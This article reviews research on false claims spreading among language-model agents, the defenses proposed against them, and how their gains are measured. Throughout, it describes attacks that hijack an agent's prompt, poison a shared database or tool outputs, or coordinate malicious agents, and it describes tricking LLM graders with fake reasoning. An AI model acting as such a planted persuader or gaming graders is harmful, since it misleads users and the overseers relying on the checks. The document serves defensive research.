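# Measuring the accuracy gains and costs of defenses against misinformation between language-model agents

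## How do false claims spread between agents, and what do the defenses do?

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents, each run by a large language model, that exchange messages to complete one task. Developers build such systems with frameworks such as AutoGen, CAMEL and MetaGPT and use them for programming, mathematics and research questions. They hope that agents criticizing one another's work will catch mistakes that a single model would miss. But the messages can also spread one agent's mistake to all the others. In this setting, misinformation means a false claim that looks harmless, whether an attacker planted it or an agent passed it on by mistake. A filter that screens for abusive or dangerous text will usually let such a claim through because it contains neither.

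Since early 2025, researchers have proposed several defenses, most with reported gains in accuracy. Interpreting these gains requires knowing how the agents pass messages and at what point the defense intervenes.

### Agents, channels and rounds

Most of this research describes a multi-agent system as a directed graph. Each agent is a node, and an edge from one agent to another means that the first can send messages to the second. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each node a language model (the backbone model), a role, a memory, and a set of tools such as web search. The pattern of edges is called the topology. In a chain each agent exchanges messages only with its neighbors, in a star all messages pass through a hub, in a tree the links branch out, and in a random graph the links are chosen at random. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in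 Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) uses a planning agent that splits up each task and chooses a topology for each one, with teams of three to six agents.

In each round, the agents read their neighbors' messages and answer again. Wang and colleagues have the agents take turns within a round, so that each agent answers only after the agents that send it messages. A claim can therefore travel the length of a chain within the first round.

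After the last round, the system has to turn the agents' answers into one. Many experiments take a majority vote. Others keep the last speaker's answer or use a concluding agent, which reads the record of the conversation and writes the final answer. To win a vote, an attacker needs more agents to support the false answer than the true one, but under the last-speaker rule it is enough for the last agent to give the false answer.

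Adding communication links between agents does not reliably improve accuracy. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) varied the number of links among five agents answering mathematics and statistics questions, some of them instructed to inject errors. Accuracy leveled off at six of the ten possible links and fell beyond seven, which they attributed to information overload.

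### One false claim among five agents

Suppose five agents, A to E, form a ring, and each exchanges messages with its two neighbors. They are asked whether Mercury, Venus, Jupiter or Saturn has the shortest day. The right answer is Jupiter, whose day lasts just under ten hours, compared with roughly ten and a half for Saturn. An attacker has rewritten E's prompt so that E argues for Saturn. In round 1, before any agent has read the others' messages, A, B and C answer Jupiter. E answers Saturn, and so does D, through an ordinary mistake. Jupiter wins the vote three to two, so the system answers correctly.

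In round 2, A reads B's message, which gives Jupiter as the answer, and E's, which gives Saturn and cites an invented spacecraft measurement that puts Saturn's day at nine hours and twelve minutes. A switches to Saturn and the other four keep their answers, so Saturn now leads three to two. This result depended on D's earlier mistake. An attacker and one agent it persuades have only two of the five votes, so a lone attacker needs either to persuade a second agent or to have an honest agent that was already wrong.

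E is a malicious agent, meaning that an attacker controls its prompt, memory or tools. A is an infected agent, meaning that no attacker controls it but it has adopted a false claim from another agent and may pass it on. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines an infected agent more precisely as one outside the attacker's control that answered correctly at the start and answers wrongly in a later round. D is neither malicious nor infected, because no attacker controls it and its answer was wrong from the start.

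If the operator silences E after round 2, A still holds the invented measurement and will send it to B in round 3. Zhou and colleagues tested for this by letting malicious agents act for one round, then dealing with either the malicious agents alone or the infected agents as well. After three rounds, the share of agents giving wrong or harmful output was higher when they dealt with the malicious agents alone, by 11% for attacks through memory and by 30% for attacks through tools.

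That share is the attack success rate (ASR), which differs from the system's accuracy. In the ring, ASR rises from 40% to 60% between the two rounds, while accuracy on the question drops from 100% to zero. Both change more gradually when averaged over many questions. Zhou and colleagues tested undefended random graphs of GPT-4o-mini agents on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They found 36.0% of agents wrong after one round, 50.2% after two and 59.3% after three. The majority vote was right on 65.3%, 50.3% and 41.7% of questions in those rounds. Agents running the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B did worse, with the vote right on only 16.7% of questions by the third round, so a larger backbone model does not by itself protect the system.

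False claims do not spread equally in every setting, however. On grade-school arithmetic, the share of wrong GPT-4o-mini agents rose only from 6.7% to 18.0%, perhaps because an agent can redo the calculation instead of trusting a neighbor. Under tool attacks, the share of wrong Qwen3 agents fell slightly over the three rounds, from 17.7% to 14.3%. Correct answers can spread too. Ebrahimi and colleagues saw agents instructed to mislead sometimes switch to the correct answer after reading honest agents' messages. They give this as one explanation for why a plain majority vote could succeed even with three adversaries in a team of five.

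### Where the claims come in

An attacker can reach an agent through its prompt, its memory or its tools. Li and colleagues tested all three routes on 108 tasks that require planning, debugging or analysis, with four to eight prepared false arguments for each task. For the prompt attack, they added the false goal to the instructions of one randomly chosen agent, which then tried to persuade its neighbors. For the memory attack, they put the false arguments into a document database that all the agents consult. For the tool attack, they altered the output of a simulated tool so that the agent received the false claim as an ordinary result. Across the attacks, the task success rate fell from 87.47% to 67.70%.

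The database attack is hard for some defenses to detect because every agent may retrieve the same false document, so there may be no single agent whose behavior stands out from the group. Memory attacks in other experiments are narrower. Wang and colleagues, for instance, insert false messages into the memory of particular agents, which then spread the resulting conclusions. The term "memory attack" can therefore refer to different attacks in different papers.

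These are laboratory set-ups, but they imitate a setting that exists. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool in which several agents can cooperate by exchanging intermediate results. An attacker could take over one agent, through text inserted into its input or a compromised connection to outside software, and use it to send misleading suggestions to the others while it still looked like any other participant.

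False claims can spread without an attacker if an honest agent reads something false. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave false passages to some members of a team. All members followed the same debate rules, and none were told to deceive. A false passage relevant to the question lowered the accuracy of an agent working alone by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Irrelevant or empty passages of similar length typically lowered accuracy by at most 6 points.

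In teams of three with one misinformed member, agents that disagreed with the misinformed member adopted its answer no more often than that of any other agent they disagreed with. But the misinformed member disagreed with a given peer in 50 to 93% of pairs, compared with 7 to 39% for agents that had read nothing false, which gave its answer more chances to spread. Others adopted its answer in 24 to 62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

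A lone misinformed agent usually loses the vote. Becker and colleagues compared the three-agent debates with a majority vote, without discussion, among three separate answers from the same model, one of them also produced after reading the false passage. Debate did no better than this vote, so the protection came from outnumbering the misinformed agent. Discussion helped only when misinformed agents were in the majority, and even then not for every model and task.

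### Three kinds of defense

Some defenses correct messages in transit. A checker, usually another language model, reads each message before the recipient does and rewrites what it judges to be false. In ARGUS, proposed by Li and colleagues, a corrective agent monitors selected channels. For the first round, ARGUS favors channels that lie on many of the shortest routes through the graph, since a claim is likely to cross them. The corrective agent goes through each message sentence by sentence, compares the claims with what its own model learned in training, and replaces a falsehood with a correction and a reason for it. It also infers the attacker's goal, and in later rounds ARGUS moves it toward channels whose messages come closest to that goal. In the ring, a checker between E and A would remove the nine-hour figure before A read it. ARGUS needs no training, but checking takes additional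 model calls, and their number grows with the number of messages because Li and colleagues monitored all channels but one in their reported experiments. They also acknowledge that checking claims about recent or fast-changing facts will probably require more than the knowledge the model gained in training. Becker and colleagues tested a simpler defense that requires no additional calls, a sentence in each agent's prompt warning that outside information may be unreliable.

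Reliability weighting changes how much each agent's answer counts at the end and leaves the messages unaltered. In the scheme of Ebrahimi and colleagues, every agent can start with a score of 0.5. After each question a judge, a language model outside the team, grades the final answer on a scale from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. Each score then rises or falls in proportion to the grade multiplied by the contribution, so an agent that contributed heavily to a bad answer loses the most. Suppose that after a few dozen questions the ring's scores are 0.7 for B and C, 0.6 for A, 0.5 for D and 0.2 for E (invented numbers). A weighted vote gives Jupiter 1.4 and Saturn 1.3, so the right answer wins although three of the five agents chose the wrong one. The extra computation is two calls to the judge per round. Contributions can also be calculated with the Shapley value,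 a formula from game theory that averages how much the grade changes when one agent's answer is added to each possible subset of the others, but the number of subsets doubles with every added agent. The scheme is evidently weak when a team is new, because there is no record to base the scores on, and when the judge misgrades answers, because the wrong agents then gain weight.

Finally, detectors look for the suspect agents themselves. Wang and colleagues convert each round's messages into numerical vectors and feed them to a graph neural network, a model that classifies each node by its own features and those of its neighbors. The network estimates the probability that each agent is under attack, and the program removes the flagged agents' outgoing channels before the next round. Feng and Pan instead give each agent its own detector, which ranks the agent's neighbors by the credibility of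 their messages and drops the lowest-ranked. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) test another detector of malicious agents against prompt, tool and memory attacks. Zhou and colleagues estimate separately whether an agent is malicious or infected. They replace malicious agents with copies of one that looks trustworthy, and they have a language model rewrite infected agents' replies, a technique borrowed from the message-checking defenses.

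Much of the computation for a trained detector happens before deployment, when its developers must simulate attacks, record the conversations and label them for training. Once deployed, the detector runs every round, and any rewriting adds model calls. The detector of Zhou and colleagues must observe at least one round before it can flag an agent, which limits what it can prevent. In the ring, flagging E after round 1 keeps the invented measurement from reaching A, but flagging it after round 2 is too late to protect A. Cutting E's channels does not by itself remove E's vote. If the detector flags B by mistake, a false positive, it removes one of the agents that had the right answer.

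### Four accuracies

Any of these defenses can also do harm. A checker can change a true statement to a false one, a scoring system can mark down an honest agent that was unlucky, and a detector can isolate an agent for disagreeing with the group. An evaluation therefore needs to measure the system's accuracy in four conditions: with and without an attack, each with and without the defense. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

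| Invented numbers | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| No attack and no planted false claim (clean accuracy) | 85% | 83% |
| Under attack | 60% | 78% |

In this invented example, the attack lowers the undefended system's accuracy by 25 points (first column). The defense recovers 18 of those points when there is an attack (bottom row) but lowers accuracy by 2 points when there isn't (top row). The 87.47% and 67.70% that Li and colleagues measured before adding any defense are the two first-column entries for their system. A paper that reports only the bottom row omits the accuracy lost on ordinary tasks, which can decide whether the defense is worth using. With the invented figures, the defended system is more accurate overall only if more than one task in ten is under attack, and this comparison leaves out the tokens and time the defense uses.

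## How is the benefit of a defense scored?

Published evaluations score defenses in different ways, whereas the table of four accuracies assumes that every answer is either right or wrong and that all evaluations count the same thing. Some evaluations count how many agents end up wrong, while others measure whether the team's vote is right, how closely a written answer follows the attacker's false goal, or how well a detector ranks the suspects. A defense can improve one of these scores while another stays the same or gets worse, so a reported gain means little unless the reader knows which score improved.

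### Wrong agents and lost votes

The attack success rate counts agents. For each question, one divides the number of agents that gave the wrong or harmful output by the size of the team, and then averages over the questions:

ASR = average over all questions of (agents with wrong or harmful output ÷ agents in the team)

ASR@3 is the ASR after three rounds. In the ring of five agents from the previous section, ASR was 60% in round 2. That 60% includes D's own mistake and E's answer, which the attacker dictated. Counting only the four agents the attacker didn't control would give 50%.

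Counting the malicious agent in ASR favors defenses that replace it over those that only isolate it. If INFA-GUARD, the defense of Zhou and colleagues, replaced E with a copy of a trustworthy agent such as B, ASR in the ring would fall from 60% to 40% even if A still relied on the invented measurement. A defense that only cuts E's outgoing channels would not produce this reduction, because E would still answer Saturn.

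Majority-vote accuracy counts questions instead:

Majority-vote accuracy = questions on which the vote gives the right answer ÷ all questions

Zhou and colleagues call this the "MAS defense success rate", with MAS short for multi-agent system. The name is a little misleading, since a system with no defense also has such a rate. For prompt and memory attacks, the rate is the accuracy of the vote, but for tool attacks it is the share of cases in which most agents resist. An agent that ignores a malicious instruction counts as resisting even if it then fails to do what the user wanted, so a rate of 98% under tool attacks does not mean 98% accuracy.

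A defense can reduce the number of wrong agents without changing the vote. Suppose four of the five agents wrongly answer Saturn and a defense corrects one of them. ASR falls from 80% to 60%, but Saturn still wins, three to two. Correcting a second agent lowers ASR by the same 20 points, but it also gives the user the right answer.

Over several questions, ASR can improve while the accuracy of the vote gets worse. Suppose that without a defense, all five agents are wrong on four questions out of ten and right on the other six. ASR is 40%, and the vote is right on 60% of the questions. With the defense, three agents are wrong on each of five questions, and nobody is wrong on the rest. ASR improves to 30%, but the vote is now right on only 50%. The defense removed errors from questions the team still got wrong, and the remaining errors were spread over one more question.

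Something similar happened when Zhou and colleagues compared their own defense with several older ones. On CommonsenseQA with GPT-4o-mini agents, the AgentSafe defense lowered ASR from 59.3% to 55.6%, but the vote's accuracy also fell, from 41.7% to 40.0%. With Qwen3 agents, one version of the AgentXposed defense lowered ASR from 79.3% to 78.0% and left the vote's accuracy at 16.7%. Another version raised ASR under memory attacks from 44.0% to 46.0%, but the vote's accuracy rose from 53.3% to 58.3%. These differences are small, and some could be due to chance.

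The gap is larger for Inspector, which adds an agent to review the others' messages. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, it cut the ASR of GPT-4o-mini agents from 41.0% to 19.2%, but vote accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 62.7%. G-Safeguard reached nearly the same ASR, 17.5%, but its vote was right on 81.7% of questions, a difference that ASR alone would not show.

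The share of lost votes can never be more than twice the ASR, because a team loses a vote only if at least half of its agents are wrong (counting a tie as a loss). This limit is a useful check on published numbers. In the same comparison, a defense called Challenger lowered ASR on grade-school arithmetic from 18.0% to 14.2%, while the share of correct votes fell from 81.7% to 71.7%. The team thus lost 28.3% of the votes, just under the limit of 28.4%. For that to happen, practically every lost question would have to be an exact tie, with no agent wrong on any other question. That seems unlikely, and the two scores may instead have treated ties or unreadable answers differently. Inspector's figures on MMLU are also close to the limit, with 37.3% of votes lost against a maximum of 38.4%. Both examples are therefore weaker evidence of a real divergence between the scores than they first appear.

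At the other extreme, if all agents agree with one another on every question, ASR and vote accuracy add up to 100%, so a lower ASR and a higher vote accuracy are the same improvement reported twice. INFA-GUARD's results for GPT-4o-mini under prompt attacks add up to 100% on all three question sets: 23.3% and 76.7%, 15.0% and 85.0%, and 6.7% and 93.3%.

Of the two, the vote is closer to what a user cares about, provided that the system takes a vote rather than having the last speaker or a concluding agent write the answer. But a team that wins five to nothing scores the same as one that wins three to two, even though persuading a single agent can overturn the narrower result, as happened in the ring between rounds 1 and 2. A shrinking margin shows up in ASR before it changes the vote, which is a good reason to report both for every round.

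### Ranking the suspects

Detectors produce something different, a suspicion score for each agent. The usual measure of how well these scores separate malicious from honest agents is the AUC:

AUC = probability that a random malicious agent gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest one (a tie counts as half)

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of malicious agents the detector catches against the share of honest ones it flags by mistake, as the score needed to flag an agent falls. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ring has one malicious agent, E, and four others, which makes four pairs to compare. If E scores higher than A, B and C but lower than D, the detector ranks three of the four pairs correctly and the AUC is 0.75.

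Suppose that after round 2 the detector gives E a score of 0.9, A 0.4, D 0.3, B 0.2 and C 0.1. E ranks above everyone else, so the AUC is a perfect 1. The program cuts E's outgoing channels, but too late to protect A, and E keeps its vote. Saturn therefore wins three to two, as it would have without the detector. Removing E's vote as well would only produce a tie. The AUC is the same whether the detector finds E before or after the false claim has spread.

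It also depends on which agents count as malicious. A is infected, but most detectors' labels would class it as honest. A detector that gave A the highest score and E the second highest would get an AUC of 0.75, even though it had ranked the two agents that could pass on the invented measurement above all the others.

An operator has to choose one threshold, but the AUC covers all of them. In the ring, the AUC is perfect, yet a threshold of 0.95 would flag nobody and one of 0.15 would flag everybody except C. The share of flagged agents who are innocent also depends on how common attacks are. A detector with an AUC above 0.9 could quite possibly catch 80% of malicious agents and wrongly flag 10% of honest ones. Suppose it monitors 100 teams of five, and ten of the teams contain one malicious agent each. It would catch eight of the ten malicious agents but also flag 49 of the 490 honest ones,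 so about six out of every seven flagged agents would be innocent. The AUC would be the same if every team were under attack, since it doesn't depend on the proportion of malicious agents.

When researchers pool agents from many conversations, the AUC compares a malicious agent in one team with honest agents in others. At run time, though, the detector has to choose among the members of a single team, perhaps on a question where every agent sounds suspicious. A detector can score well on the pooled AUC partly by recognizing which conversations contain an attack, even if it is not very good at identifying which agent is responsible. Averaging AUCs computed within each team would avoid this problem, but teams without a malicious agent would still need a separate count of false positives.

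### Scoring written answers

Votes and answer keys work for multiple-choice questions and arithmetic. They are less use for the 108 planning, debugging and analysis tasks on which Li and colleagues tested ARGUS, because two good answers may share hardly a sentence. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the output and derived two scores from its grades:

Misinformation toxicity = average grade, from 0 to 10, for how closely the output follows the attacker's false goal

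Task success rate = tasks that the grader judges successfully completed ÷ all tasks

Lower toxicity is better, but even with no attack their systems averaged 1.28 rather than 0, and under attack they averaged about 4.71. Because toxicity is an average, it can also hide how the damage is distributed. Ten answers that each contain a trace of the false claim, graded 1, have the same average as nine clean answers and one that adopts the claim completely. The single bad answer is probably worse for somebody who acts on the answers.

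The task success rate has a different weakness in that it reduces a long answer to a yes or a no. If a grader rates three answers 5, 7 and 9 for quality, two of them succeed with a pass mark of 6 but only one with a pass mark of 8. A defense that mostly improves mediocre answers could therefore look strong or useless depending on the pass mark, which Li and colleagues do not state in the June 2025 version of their paper.

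Toxicity and task success need not improve together, since an answer can avoid the attacker's claim and still fail the task. When Li and colleagues applied G-Safeguard to teams of GPT-4o agents, average toxicity across the three attack types fell by nearly a fifth, from 4.90 to 4.04, but task success also fell, from 67.1% to 65.6%. A plausible explanation is that when G-Safeguard cuts off a flagged agent, the others lose its share of the work along with its false claims. That work may be hard to replace when each agent is writing a different part of a plan.

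If each task ran once under each attack, the drop in success amounts to only about five of 324 runs, which could be chance. But there is no sign of the gain in success that the toxicity figure would suggest. A simpler baseline, Self-Check, barely changed toxicity in the same teams (4.75) and had a success rate of 68.4%. G-Safeguard clearly beats Self-Check on toxicity but comes last on completed tasks, behind the system with no defense. For a user who wants the task done, success should be the main score, and toxicity is more useful for finding out why a defense succeeded or failed.

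### How much of the loss comes back?

A gain of ten points means one thing if the attack cost the system twelve points and another if it cost forty. The recovered share puts the gain in proportion to the damage:

Recovered share = (defended accuracy under attack − undefended accuracy under attack) ÷ (undefended clean accuracy − undefended accuracy under attack)

With the invented figures from the previous section, the recovered share is (78 − 60) ÷ (85 − 60), or 72%. It is 0% if the defense doesn't change accuracy under attack, and 100% if the defense restores accuracy to its level without an attack. It is negative if the defense lowers accuracy further, and it can exceed 100% if the defense also corrects mistakes that the attack didn't cause.

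For ARGUS, the measure is task success instead of accuracy, and the clean figure is the 87.47% mentioned earlier. Averaged over the four backbone models in Li and colleagues' main results, task success under attack is 70.80% without a defense and 78.03% with ARGUS. The recovered share is therefore 7.23 ÷ 16.67, or roughly 43%, and the defended system remains more than nine points below its level without an attack.

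However, the text of the same paper gives 67.70% for the undefended system under attack, about three points lower than the average of the main results. The choice of starting point changes every measure of the gain:

| ARGUS, task success rate | Starting from the average of the main results | Starting from the figure in the text |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defense | 87.47% | 87.47% |
| Under attack, no defense | 70.80% | 67.70% |
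| Under attack, with ARGUS | 78.03% | 78.03% |
| Gain in percentage points | 7.23 | 10.33 |
| Gain relative to the undefended system | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Recovered share | 43% | 52% |

The first column of figures is safer to rely on because it compares the system with and without ARGUS on the same four models and the same attacks. The match is still imperfect, because the 87.47% appears in the text next to the 67.70% and may come from a different set of runs than the main results.

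According to the abstract, ARGUS improves task success under attack by "approximately 10.33%", and Li and colleagues kept that figure in the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It is unclear from the abstract whether this is a gain in percentage points (the difference between two success rates) or a relative gain (that difference divided by the starting rate). It is probably in points, because it exactly matches the difference between 78.03% and 67.70%, the lower starting figure. But it is also close to the 10.2% relative gain in the main results, where success rises by only about 7 points. A reader who took 10.33% as a relative gain on 67.70% would expect the defended system to complete 74.7% of its tasks rather than 78.0%.

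Toxicity has a similar problem. The abstracts of both the June 2025 and ICLR versions give an average reduction of 28.17%, but the introduction to the June 2025 version gives 38.24%. The smaller figure is the mean of the relative reductions for the three types of attack. The larger one appears to be the recovered share applied to toxicity. The attacks raised toxicity from 1.28 to 4.71, an increase of 3.43, and ARGUS brought it down to about 3.40, which removes 38% of the increase. Both calculations are legitimate, but they should have different names. The second is arguably fairer to the defense, because a defense against an attack can't be expected to remove the 1.28 that was there without one.

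As with ARGUS, Zhou and colleagues report a percentage without saying whether it is relative or in percentage points. Their abstract says INFA-GUARD reduces ASR by an average of 33%. Across their ten main tests, average ASR falls from 43.1% to 10.2%, a drop of 33 points and a relative reduction of 76%, so a reader who takes the 33% as relative could underestimate the result. Elsewhere, they report the same comparison both ways. Under memory attacks on GPT-4o-mini agents, ASR was 18.0% with G-Safeguard and 6.1% with INFA-GUARD, which they describe once as an advantage of "over 11%" and once as a relative reduction of 66%.

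The recovered share avoids this ambiguity but becomes unstable when an attack does little damage. If an attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 88% and a defense raises it to 89%, the recovered share is 50%, even though the one-point gain might well be noise. The recovered share also doesn't measure how the defense changes accuracy when there is no attack. Calculating it requires the undefended clean accuracy, which is missing from evaluations that report only results under attack. It is most informative when reported with the three accuracies used to calculate it.

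### Can a language model grade the answers?

All of the ARGUS figures are based on grades from GPT-4o, and the June 2025 version does not report checking those grades against human ones. The most relevant evidence on such graders comes from a separate team. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a bad answer can be altered to trick a language model into grading it well. They had a model write deliberately poor answers to tasks in translation, summarization, programming, mathematics and other areas, checked by hand that the answers were poor, and then altered them with 15 attack methods. In one test, the grader scored each answer by itself, and an attack succeeded if it raised the score. In another, the grader chose between the poor answer and a correct reference answer, and an attack succeeded if the grader preferred the poor one.

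Graders were vulnerable in both tests. Some of the consistently successful attacks were fixed text, such as a ready-made chain of fake reasoning, that an attacker can insert without seeing the grader's scores. How easily a grader could be misled depended heavily on the model and the wording of the grading prompt, and models with stronger reasoning had no consistent advantage. In one comparison of ten grading models, GPT-4o's scores shifted least on average, although JudgeLM-13B had the lowest share of successful attacks.

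Li, Xu and colleagues studied authors who write for the grader, whereas the attackers in the ARGUS experiments try to convince other agents, so these results do not give an error rate for the ARGUS scores. But a false argument that persuades a GPT-4o agent may also persuade a GPT-4o grader, particularly where the model's knowledge is unreliable, and the grader would then pass an answer it should have failed.

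Whether such mistakes distort the measured benefit depends on whether they are equally common in every condition. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 10% of bad answers and wrongly fails 5% of good ones, no matter where the answers come from. Then

measured success = 0.10 + 0.85 × true success

and every difference between two conditions shrinks to 85% of its true size. With the invented accuracies of 85%, 60% and 78%, the real gain of 18 points would show up as 15.3. The recovered share would still be 72%, because the gain and the loss shrink by the same factor. This is a real advantage of the recovered share for tasks that need a language model as grader.

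The advantage disappears if the grader treats defended answers differently. There is some reason to worry about this with ARGUS, because the reasons it attaches to its corrections may carry over into the final answer and make the answer look more careful than it is. If the grader in the example passes 20% of bad answers from the defended system but still only 10% of the others, the measured recovered share rises from 72% to 82% although the defense hasn't improved. To rule this out, researchers would have to have people mark a sample of answers from each condition without knowing which came from the defended system, and report the grader's errors separately for each condition.

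## How much accuracy do fact-checking and warnings win back?

Defenses that act on the content of messages range from ARGUS, which puts a checker on nearly every channel, to a one-sentence warning in each agent's prompt. All those with detailed results judge claims by what a language model learned in training. They can therefore recover accuracy only on claims the model can recognize as false, and nearly all the misinformation in the tasks used to test ARGUS is of this kind.

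### How ARGUS chooses channels and rewrites messages

For the first round, ARGUS ranks the channels by this score:

Route score of a channel = sum over all pairs of agents of (shortest routes between the two that use the channel ÷ all shortest routes between the two)

In a chain of five agents, a channel leading to the middle agent carries messages for six sender-receiver pairs, while a channel starting at either end carries messages for four. ARGUS first selects each agent's highest-scoring outgoing channel, so that the checks cover as many senders as possible. It then adds the next-highest-scoring channels until it reaches the number the operator set.

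The corrective agent that checks these channels looks for false facts, gaps in logic, breaches of common sense and vague wording. A correction explains the error, may concede what was right in the original, and is meant to fit into the message so that the conversation can continue. Li and colleagues deliberately make the corrections persuasive because the recipient may already have read several arguments for the false claim.

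To choose channels for the next round, ARGUS converts the corrective agent's notes on the attacker's goal and the sentences on each channel into vectors. It then measures how similar each sentence is to the notes, ignoring similarities below 0.4 (a perfect match is 1). A channel's new score gives 60% of the weight to its highest similarity, 20% to its route score and 20% to the number of messages it carried. In the ring from the first section, the corrective agent might read E's first message and note the goal "convince the others that Saturn has the shortest day". Any channel carrying a sentence about the length of Saturn's day would then rank high in the next round, including A's channels if A had begun to repeat the claim.

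### Gains by type of attack

Li and colleagues ran their planning, debugging and analysis tasks for five rounds with each of four backbone models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-2.0-flash. Averaged over the four models, the results for the three routes of attack were:

| Route of attack | Toxicity without → with ARGUS | Task success without → with ARGUS | Recovered share of task success |
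|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4.88 → 3.50 | 67.6% → 75.5% | 40% |
| Shared database | 4.93 → 3.93 | 69.5% → 74.5% | 28% |
| Tool | 4.32 → 2.77 | 75.3% → 84.1% | 72% |

The recovered shares are rough because they use the same clean success rate, 87.47%, for all three routes, but their order makes sense given where ARGUS intervenes. A false tool result reaches one agent first, and the corrective agent has a chance to catch it when it crosses a channel to the others. Every agent can retrieve a false document directly from the shared database, without a channel, and can retrieve it again after reading a correction. The prompt attack falls between the two, perhaps because the malicious agent's messages pass through the corrective agent but the malicious agent also writes its own share of the work.

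The gains are also uneven across models. Success rose by 11.0 points for GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 for GPT-4o, but only by 4.4 for Gemini-2.0-flash and 3.6 for DeepSeek-V3, which already had the highest success rate under attack. GPT-4o-mini under tool attacks (20.9 points) and GPT-4o under prompt attacks (17.5 points) account for 44% of the total gain across the twelve combinations of model and attack. The other ten average just under five points.

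Some of those smaller gains amount to very few tasks. The dataset has 108 tasks, but half of the undefended success rates, including 56.25% and 83.75%, are exact multiples of 1.25%. These values are possible with 80 scored tasks but not with 108. If 80 tasks were scored, the smallest gain in the results table, 2.69 points for DeepSeek-V3 under prompt attacks, is about two tasks.

### What happens when the checker has the truth?

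To find out which parts of ARGUS matter, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time. In a further test they gave the corrective agent the truth about the planted claim. They report toxicity for each version, where lower is better:

| Version | Prompt | Database | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4.88 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| ARGUS | 3.50 | 3.93 | 2.77 |
| Without moving the checks between rounds | 4.55 | 4.56 | 3.80 |
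| Without step-by-step reasoning in the rewriting | 3.90 | 4.15 | 2.98 |
| Without correction over several rounds | 4.63 | 4.61 | 3.88 |
| With the truth supplied | 3.32 | 3.77 | 2.54 |

Giving ARGUS the truth lowered toxicity only from 3.50 to 3.32 under prompt attacks, and by similarly small amounts under database and tool attacks. The systems scored 1.28 without an attack, so ARGUS alone had left about 2.2 points of added toxicity under prompt attacks. Supplying the truth removed 8% of the added toxicity under prompt attacks, 6% under database attacks and 15% under tool attacks. Most of the remaining damage therefore seems to have causes other than gaps in the checker's knowledge.

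One likely place is the last step, where the concluding agent reads the record of everything the agents said and did, including tool results and the malicious agent's own work. Some of this never crossed a monitored channel. Recipients may also have disbelieved accurate corrections, and the grader could have contributed if it gave toxicity points to answers that mentioned the false claim only to reject it. Li and colleagues did not separate these possibilities. They could have done so by recording, for each task, whether the false claim survived in the corrected messages and whether it reappeared in the final answer.

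This result is weak evidence about how much a checker's knowledge matters in general, though. Li and colleagues define misinformation as content that contradicts a model's existing knowledge, and their instructions for generating the dataset required false claims that a well-trained model should be able to recognize. The corrective agent usually already had the correct information, so supplying it was bound to add little. The same test on claims about last week's events might produce quite different results.

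Repeated correction mattered far more. Without it, ARGUS lost 82% of its reduction in toxicity under prompt attacks. Moving the checks between rounds appears almost as valuable, with a loss of 76% when it was removed, but this is hard to explain. ARGUS monitored all channels but one in the reported experiments, so moving the checks should only change which channel is unmonitored. Either this test used fewer channels or the removal also disabled something else. Until that is clear, the figure is weak evidence for the value of moving the checks.

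The benefit of correcting in every round fits a simple model of how claims spread. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, track the probability that each agent has adopted one particular false claim. In each round, a neighbor that holds the claim passes it on with probability β, and an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ. While few agents hold the claim, it gains ground if

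β × ρ > δ

where ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of channels, measures how well connected the agents are. For a ring, ρ is 2. In one decentralized network, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, meaning that agents readily picked up the claim and rarely dropped it.

If the ring had these values and a checker stopped a share c of the false messages, β would fall to (1 − c) × 0.37, and the claim would stop spreading only if c exceeded about 97%. A less accurate checker would still slow the spread, which may be enough when a task ends after three or five rounds. But a check that runs only once leaves β at its full value for the rest of the task.

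Xie and colleagues also propose a defense, a layer that tracks individual claims through the messages and intervenes when an error starts to spread. According to their abstract, it prevented "final infection" in at least 89% of runs. Infection means that agents adopted the false claim, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy and can't be compared with ARGUS's accuracy gains.

### Correcting sentences from cooperating attackers

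ARGUS rewrites false passages but leaves the sender's standing in the team untouched. A newer defense, STAR, corrects sentences and also takes away the sender's vote. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, published it in May 2026. After each round, a language model called the verifier receives the question and one agent's answer, split into numbered sentences. In a single call it marks each sentence as true or false, states its confidence between 0 and 1, and writes a correction for each false one. STAR then adds up the confidence scores of the false sentences:

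Suspicion score of an agent = sum of the verifier's confidence over all sentences it marks as false

If the score exceeds 0.3, STAR inserts the corrections into the agent's message before the others read it and excludes the agent from the final vote. In the ring, the verifier might reject E's invented measurement with a confidence of 0.8 and D's mistaken claim about Saturn with 0.6. Both agents would lose their votes. A would read the measurement together with its correction, and if A kept its answer, Jupiter would win three to nothing. STAR treats lying and mistaken agents the same way. That helps here, but an honest agent would also lose its vote if the verifier wrongly rejected just one of its sentences with a confidence of 0.31.

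Luo and colleagues tested STAR against two malicious agents in a team of five. The team was arranged as a tree and discussed each question for three rounds before voting. In one version of the attack, the malicious agents worked independently toward the same wrong answer. In the other, each one read its ally's latest message and judged how persuasive it was, then endorsed the argument if it was strong or offered a new one for the same answer if it wasn't. Cooperation made the attack more effective. Undefended teams had an average success rate of 35.7% against independent attackers and 30.3% against cooperating ones. The abstract gives this as "a relative drop of 5.34%", but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative drop is 15%.

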